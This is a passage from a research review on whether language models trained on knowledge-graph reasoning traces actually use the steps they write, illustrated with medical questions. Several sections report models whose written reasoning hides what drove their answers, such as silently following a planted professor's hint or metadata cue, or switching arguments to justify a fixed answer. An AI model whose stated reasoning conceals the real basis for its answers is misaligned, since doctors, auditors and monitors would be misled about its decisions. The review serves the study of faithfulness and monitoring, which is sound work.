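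*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) shows how much the choice of triples matters. Six language models answered questions with triples from a graph in the prompt. Removing the triples on the path to the answer eliminated most of the benefit of the graph. Replacing all the other triples with facts about an unrelated entity changed the F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by only 0.003. The models had no trouble ignoring irrelevant triples when the right ones were present. A student model answering from memory has a harder task, because the right triples aren't in its prompt.

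Still, fine-tuning does teach something about choosing a path. When the student reads about a tired man with diabetes and has to predict the word "kidneys", the loss rewards it for making the right connection from the question alone. After thousands of examples, it may learn which complications go with which symptoms. But it rarely sees a wrong first choice and the reasoning that corrects it. A trace written from the known path is unlikely to include a step that considers heart failure and rejects it because the history doesn't fit, before turning to the kidneys. The student may not need that skill on familiar cases, but on an unusual one it could follow its first association without checking whether it fits.

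Sometimes the path doesn't contain the deciding fact either. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) includes the question "Who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1999?" The path it gives connects the candidates only to the office and doesn't mention the year. A teacher writing from this path has to pick the right person from memory or from the answer in its prompt, and the trace will look much the same in both cases. The path for the aripiprazole question also lacks the deciding fact, but the teacher filled that gap with sound reasoning of its own.

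Dedhia and colleagues left the correct letter out of the prompt, which may help a little even though the path usually reveals the answer. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that arguing towards a stated answer does more harm than seeing it.

### Comparisons on graphs

*KBQA-R1* (2025) provides the closest graph-based test of these arguments. It trains Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions by sending commands to Freebase, such as following a relation or combining two sets of results. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as the teacher and wrote two sets of training examples. It tried each question unaided for the first set, while for the second it was shown the next correct command at every step and wrote the reasoning for it. The researchers kept the attempts that reached the right answer and removed the hints. The table shows the student's F1 scores after fine-tuning.

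| Benchmark | Examples kept, unaided | Examples kept, with commands | Student, unaided traces | Student, traces with commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA | 17,248 | 29,384 | 73.8 | 80.2 |
| WebQuestionsSP | 1,120 | 1,505 | 65.8 | 72.1 |
| GraphQuestions | 986 | 1,562 | 41.1 | 47.8 |

Hints raised the student's score by more than six points on every benchmark, and an advantage of 4.5 to 7.8 points remained after reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that seeing the correct commands keeps the teacher from inventing justifications afterwards. But a reason written for a command the teacher was given is also a justification after the fact, so the improvement must have another source. The hinted set was 34% to 70% larger, and it probably included harder questions that the teacher could not answer without hints. Training on the same questions, with equal numbers of hinted and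 unhinted examples, would show whether the hints improved the traces or only increased their number.

The student model in *KBQA-R1* also gets feedback from the graph, which a student model trained for medicine does not. If the model chooses a wrong relation, the graph returns an empty or unexpected result, and the model can try another. A model that answers from memory cannot correct itself this way, so a tendency to commit too early should harm its accuracy more.

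Zhang and colleagues' fs1 experiment is closer to that situation, because their students had no graph at test time. Students trained on path-based traces did slightly worse on average than those trained on unaided ones. The prompt did not tell the teacher to argue for a particular answer, which may be why the harm was much smaller than in mathematics. The questions were also about general facts, where success depends heavily on what a student already knows. A medical case that requires choosing among several plausible complications would be a harder test of what students fail to learn when their traces are written from a path.

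## Does the fine-tuned model use the steps it writes?

A student model trained on graph-based traces will write fluent steps whether or not it needs them. Researchers test whether the steps produce the answer by changing, deleting or replacing a step and checking whether the answer changes too. Counting the hops in a trace, as Dedhia and colleagues did, can't show whether the model uses them, because a model can write a hop without using it.

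### Altering one step

Suppose a student has answered B, a low haemoglobin level, to the question about the tired patient with diabetes. The middle step of its trace says that damaged kidneys produce too little of the hormone that prompts the bone marrow to make red blood cells. A tester replaces that step with a false one and lets the student continue from there:

> Long-standing diabetes often damages the kidneys. Damaged kidneys produce too little of the hormone that prompts the bone marrow to make white blood cells.

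If the student relies on its steps, it should now choose C, a low white-cell count. If it still chooses B, it probably based its answer directly on the symptoms.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure the effect of replacing step $i$ as

$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

where $a$ is the model's original answer, $q$ the question, $r$ the original trace and $r^{(i)}$ the altered one. If the probability of B falls from 95% to 19%, the score is the natural logarithm of 5, or about 1.6. If it falls only to 90%, the score is about 0.05.

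The result depends on what the tester does with the rest of the trace. If the tester keeps the later sentence about low haemoglobin, the student can read the answer from it, and the altered step will seem unimportant. If the student rewrites the later steps, it may correct the mistake. *RFEval* (2026) classes a correction as faithful if the model states it, and as unfaithful if the model returns to the right answer without mentioning the error. The tester can also delete everything after the first sentence and ask for an answer immediately, but a student that has learned how kidney disease leads to anaemia might still choose B by working out the rest internally.

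An unchanged answer is therefore a warning sign of unfaithfulness but doesn't prove it, because the student may have gone through the same steps internally before writing them down. A changed answer shows that the student used the altered step, but the trace could still leave out something else that influenced the answer.

### How noisy training data teaches a model to skip steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, ran this kind of test on small models that they had trained from scratch. (They are a different group from the one that trained models on random walks.) Each training example is a short calculation with one written step, such as

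$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

The answer is 96 because numbers wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96.

Under one definition of faithfulness, a model is faithful if its written step and its answer are both correct for every problem. This definition can't distinguish a model that uses the step from one that works out the answer separately, so a second definition requires an intervention. If a tester changes the 18 in the written step to 40, a model that uses the step will answer 21, and a model that ignores it will still answer 96.

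With error-free training data, a model can get a perfect score by answering from either the written step or the original problem, yet the models learned to follow the step. Wang, Alazali and Zhong propose that training favours the simpler rule. Answering from the written step takes one operation instead of the two needed for the original problem.

They then added errors by randomly replacing a number in the problem in some examples and a number in the written step in others. The final answer always stayed correct for the original problem. The table shows how three models behaved at the end of training.

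| Errors in the problem | Errors in the step | Final behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Skips the step |
| 10% | 10% | Uses both, and is uncertain when they disagree |
| 10% | 1% | Follows the step |

Unfaithfulness rises sharply once the error rate in the step passes a threshold that depends on the error rate in the problem. When 1% of the problem is wrong, the threshold lies between 1% and 10%. The model in the first row followed the step at first, with an accuracy of about 90%, then switched to using the original problem and reached about 99%. Learning to ignore its own reasoning therefore lowered its training loss. A larger model made the switch sooner.

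How much the steps differ in complexity also affects whether the models skip one. When Wang and colleagues used problems with three operations and a written step that completed two of them, it took more errors in that step before the models began to skip it. The models still relied more on the simpler expression when it came first, so its position was not the reason.

In another experiment, some problems had a shortcut, such as a final multiplication by zero. Altering the step changed the models' predictions less on these problems, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the models skip steps. But part of this difference would appear even if a model followed the step perfectly, because multiplying by zero gives the same answer whether or not the step is altered.

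Graph-based training data can resemble the first row of the table. In MedReason, the examination question and its marked answer are mostly right, but the path that connects them may be false or irrelevant, and the filter on final answers doesn't remove such traces. If the steps often conflict with the answer, the student model may learn to predict the answer directly from the question. Many passes through the same data might make this worse, and QwQ-Med-1 was trained for 24 passes through its 8,000 questions.

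But a false triple in a graph is the same every time it appears, so a student model can learn it as a fact. In Dedhia and colleagues' pipeline, the question and the answer marked correct also come from the graph path. An error in the graph can therefore affect both the step and the answer, in which case skipping the step does not help the student match the marked answer.

Simplicity may also have the opposite effect in medicine. In the arithmetic task, going straight to the answer is harder than working through the steps. For the patient with diabetes, going straight from "tired and breathless" to "low haemoglobin" is probably easier than going through the kidneys, so a student could learn to skip the steps even from perfect traces.

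### Which models depend on their traces

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested full-sized language models on multiple-choice questions about common sense, logic and graduate-level science. They compared each model's answers before and after it wrote its reasoning, and tracked its confidence in the final answer after every step.

Distilled models, which had learned from the traces of a stronger reasoning model, changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The distilled models' confidence often rose sharply near the end of the trace, as it would if they needed the whole trace to decide.

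This doesn't make the distilled models better at reasoning. They were less certain at the start, so they had more room to change, and the instruction-tuned models often reached similar accuracy. The reinforcement learning models changed their answers less often, but their changes were more likely to correct a mistake.

A graph-trained student learns from a teacher's traces, so it is also a distilled model and might depend on its steps more than most models do. But Dedhia and colleagues started with QwQ-32B, one of the reinforcement learning models in this study, whose confidence shifted during the trace even when its answer stayed the same. Nobody knows whether fine-tuning on 24,000 traces from Gemini made it rely on its steps more or less.

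Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted cues in the questions. One was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thought a certain option was correct, and another hid the suggested answer in a block of metadata. When the model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether the cue was given as the reason in the trace.

The researchers expected traces that left out the cue to have little influence, because the model would already have settled on the suggested answer. But in two smaller distilled models, confidence in the suggested answer often grew as the model wrote a trace that never mentioned the cue. The models trained with reinforcement learning were often confident from the start, even when their traces cited the cue as a reason for the answer.

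Suppose the diabetes question came with a note that a professor favours A, a high platelet count. The note might lead a distilled model to write several sentences about inflammation and platelets, each making A more likely, without mentioning the professor. Changing one of those sentences could change the answer, so the model would pass an intervention test, but a doctor who read the trace would still be wrong about why the model chose A.

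### Judging individual traces

These experiments measure models' average behaviour, but a doctor needs to know whether to trust a particular trace. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 traces from four general-purpose models, and two experts labelled each one as faithful or unfaithful.

| | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
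| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

About 23% of the correct answers had an unfaithful trace, compared with 52% of the wrong ones. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, and the second most common was an explanation that gave only supporting evidence.

The benchmark also compares automatic methods for detecting unfaithful traces. The next table gives F1 scores, averaged here over the four models, for random guessing, adding mistakes to a trace to see whether the answer changes, and asking a language model to judge the whole trace.

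| Subject | Random guess | Adding mistakes | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25 | 52 | 59 |
| Logic | 31 | 40 | 67 |
| Factual questions | 35 | 46 | 62 |
| Biology | 37 | 41 | 60 |

Adding mistakes was much better than guessing in mathematics but only slightly better in biology. Shen and colleagues explain that a mathematical solution usually needs every step, while a trace about facts often includes steps that the answer doesn't depend on. Graph-based traces would have the same problem. In the ICD-Bench question about the girl with bone cancer, the path runs through brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide. Altering either hop shouldn't change the answer, even if the model's reasoning is faithful.

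The judge's lead should be treated with some caution. Nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly, so the experts labelled traces by looking for signs in the text, such as gaps and contradictions. This gives a language model that judges the same text an advantage over a method that tests what the answer depends on. Like the experts, the judge would also fail to flag a smooth, complete trace that the fine-tuned model never used.

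In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) found unfaithful traces without planting cues or altering steps. They asked 15 leading models and one base model pairs of yes-or-no questions whose correct answers must differ, such as whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat lies south of the river.

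Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both questions. For the first, the written reasoning correctly placed India in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. For the second, it often stated that comparing places on different continents made no sense. Other traces changed the facts, for example by giving the same film different release dates so that the same answer seemed right both times.

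Across 4,834 pairs, the share that met Arcuschin and colleagues' criteria for unfaithfulness ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a question's wording might change which facts a model recalls, and the trace would then not be an after-the-fact justification. But they found signs of the bias inside a model before it started to write.

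Checking against a graph could catch some of this, because a changed date would contradict a stored triple, but it couldn't detect a switch between two arguments whose facts are all true.

### Training on wrong traces

If a student model learns from the content of its reasoning traces, training it on wrong traces should make it perform worse. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has tested this in several experiments, with surprising results.

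The first study, *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), trained small models from scratch to find routes through mazes. Each training trace recorded the steps of A*, the search algorithm that Lv and colleagues used on Wikidata, so a program could check every step. For a second set of models, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so each example still ended with the right route but contained the reasoning for a different maze.

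On mazes like those in training, models trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, those trained on swapped traces 83.3%, and those trained without traces 10.0%. The swapped-trace models never wrote a valid trace. The gap was larger on a type of maze that allows loops, where the swapped-trace models solved 89.1% and the correct-trace models 56.2%.

Accuracy fell when a small share of the traces came from other mazes, then recovered as the share increased. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct. A model can learn to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, but when only some are irrelevant, it can't tell which to ignore. A graph with a few false triples produces this mixed kind of data.

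They also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes. For the model trained on correct traces from the looped mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Rewarding only the answer can therefore make a model's traces less reliable even as its answers become more accurate.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, moved from mazes to questions about short texts. CoTemp, one of their three datasets, includes questions such as which other employer a person had while working at a certain university. A correct trace names the type of time relation and the relevant fact, while a wrong trace gives a different relation and an irrelevant fact but still ends with the right answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

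| Student and dataset | Answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Students trained on wrong traces did better than students trained on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and worse in the other four, including the one with the largest model. Training on answers alone worked better than training on correct traces in five of the seven, so most of these questions hardly needed written steps. The wrong traces also changed the students' writing less than intended. On CoTemp, students trained on them still named the right fact in 57% to 75% of their own traces.

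The researchers also asked 100 people to rate different kinds of trace. The short, rule-based ones scored well above 4 out of 5 for clarity, while long traces from DeepSeek-R1 scored about 3.4. Yet most student models became more accurate when trained on the DeepSeek-R1 traces. The traces that readers find easiest to follow may therefore not be the best for training, which matters for anyone who chooses templates because they are easy to check.

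### When the content starts to matter

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study partly by the same group, limits these conclusions. The researchers trained small models on computer-generated word problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. An example is working out the number of organs in a salt marsh from facts about its manatees. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

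| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The content of the traces mattered when problems were too long to solve in one go. On these longer problems, swapped traces were no better than no trace, and both scores were close to the 15% that a model would get by always answering zero. Swapped traces appear to do little harm in the first column because most of the correct answers there are to short problems that a model can solve without writing anything.

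The results for scrambled traces are more puzzling. The opening sentences of these traces were an unreadable jumble of words and numbers, yet models trained on lightly scrambled traces did as well as those trained on correct ones. *State over Tokens* (2025) may help explain this, as it describes written steps as a store for the intermediate state of a computation, which need not match what the words mean to a reader. A model could therefore make full use of a trace that would mislead a doctor reading it as English.

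Even the models trained only on correct traces became less reliable on harder problems. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, compared with 31.6% on problems with 23 operations. Just over half of those invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic. Usually, a step used the wrong quantity. For example, a step might add the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands, and the total would still be right if both numbers were 21.

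Puduppully and colleagues also changed only the question at the end of a problem. The models sometimes went on to calculate quantities that the new question didn't need, nearly always ones that the original question had needed. A similar test could show whether a medical model repeats familiar paths. If the question about the patient with diabetes asked which organ was probably damaged, and the trace still continued to haemoglobin, the model would be repeating a familiar path.

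None of these experiments altered a trace at test time, so they measure whether a trace is valid, not whether it is faithful. The two differ because a model might depend heavily on a false step. But the results show that higher accuracy after training on traces is weak evidence that the student learned the reasoning in them. Among the graph-based projects, Lv and colleagues come closest to running this control. When they used irrelevant traces, accuracy fell slightly below the untrained model's, so the content of the traces did matter in KALE.

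### Training a model to depend on its steps

If a model's answers don't depend on the steps it writes, further training might make them do so. Swaroop and colleagues replace one step of a model's trace with an irrelevant fact from Wikidata or a line of arithmetic, then let the model continue. If the replacement makes the original answer less likely, they fine-tune the model on the continuation. They exclude the inserted step from the loss so that the model learns to respond to bad steps without learning to write them.

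Before training, replacing a step in Mistral 7B's written reasoning made its answer only about 7% less likely on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that combine several facts. After training, the same change made the answer about half as likely, and accuracy rose from 77% to 84%. On school mathematics, the model also relied more on its steps after training, but accuracy fell from 50% to 41%, although Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change.

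To protect accuracy, they attach the correct answer to some of the disrupted traces. This may partly defeat the purpose, because it shows the model a faulty trace followed by the right answer. When they trained without the answers, Qwen3-8B's dependence score on school mathematics was more than twice as high, but its accuracy was 39% instead of 87%.

They also warn that their collection of facts may lack suitable replacements for medical steps. A medical knowledge graph could supply those replacements. For example, a program could replace "anaemia" in (kidney disease, causes, anaemia) with another blood disorder and check that the graph doesn't list kidney disease as a cause of that disorder.

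Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, build the test into the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(a \mid q, r)\ \|\ p(a \mid q, r')\big)$$

Here $r'$ is a trace with a small logical error, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and $\lambda$ weights the second term. Training lowers the loss by making the model's predictions for the correct and incorrect traces as different as possible.

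On PubMedQA, a broken step changed 67.3% of the model's correct answers, compared with 41.4% for a model trained with rewards for good steps. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 70.1% against 71.8% for the reward-trained model. In school mathematics, the share of answers that changed rose from 22.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 85.1%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The training rewards almost exactly what this test measures, so it should produce large gains. Akter and colleagues report somewhat smaller effects, between 64% and 76%, for kinds of error that were not used in training. The training also risks making the model accept false reasoning. If a trace includes the claim that damaged kidneys cause a shortage of white cells, a good medical model should point out the error rather than choose C. The loss compares the answers directly after the broken trace, so the model has no chance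 to do this.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) avoids this by rewarding traces that help another model predict what the first would answer if the question changed. For the patient with diabetes, a useful trace would let a reader predict what the model would answer if his kidneys were healthy. The training raised a monitoring model's accuracy by 35 percentage points on questions with planted cues, though the gains did not extend to cues that argued against an answer. Predictions improved by only two points when the questions were changed in ordinary ways. Medical questions seldom contain an obvious planted cue, so the two-point gain is probably the better guide to how well the method would work on them.

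### What a doctor can and can't learn from a trace

A trace can be useful even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. If a trace gives diabetes as the cause of a patient's kidney damage and anaemia, his doctor can check each claim and order a blood test. A sound argument supports the answer regardless of where the argument came from.

The doctor has a harder task if the trace leaves out another possible cause, such as the patient's metformin. Every step would match the graph, so checking the triples would only make the doctor more confident in an incomplete explanation.

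An unfaithful trace can mislead an auditor who has to predict how the model will answer for future patients. Suppose the model always chooses low haemoglobin for tired, breathless patients, then writes about whichever disease they have. The auditor reads 200 sensible traces about kidneys and concludes that the model's answers depend on kidney function. The model then gives the same answer for a patient whose breathlessness comes from heart failure. Correcting a triple about kidneys in the training data wouldn't fix the problem, because the answer never depended on it.

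The risk is probably greatest in unusual cases, where doctors most need help. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiment, invalid traces became more common as problems moved beyond the training range, and many of them looked valid. Shen and colleagues found that 74% of traces were unfaithful on unfamiliar biology questions, compared with 20% on familiar ones.

### Graph-trained models have yet to face these tests

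The papers on QwQ-Med-3, MedReason-8B and Kansal and Jha's models do not appear to test how altering a step affects the answer. None of the four models in FaithCoT-Bench was trained on graph paths. Results from mazes, arithmetic and general-purpose models suggest what to look for, but they can't show how faithful a graph-trained medical model is.

KG-SFT and KALE provide some indirect evidence, since both improved the answers that student models gave without writing any steps. This suggests that such training can change what a model knows or associates, and that the answer may already be available before the model writes its first step. Neither paper compares the same model with and without written steps, so this evidence doesn't show what happens when the model does write them.
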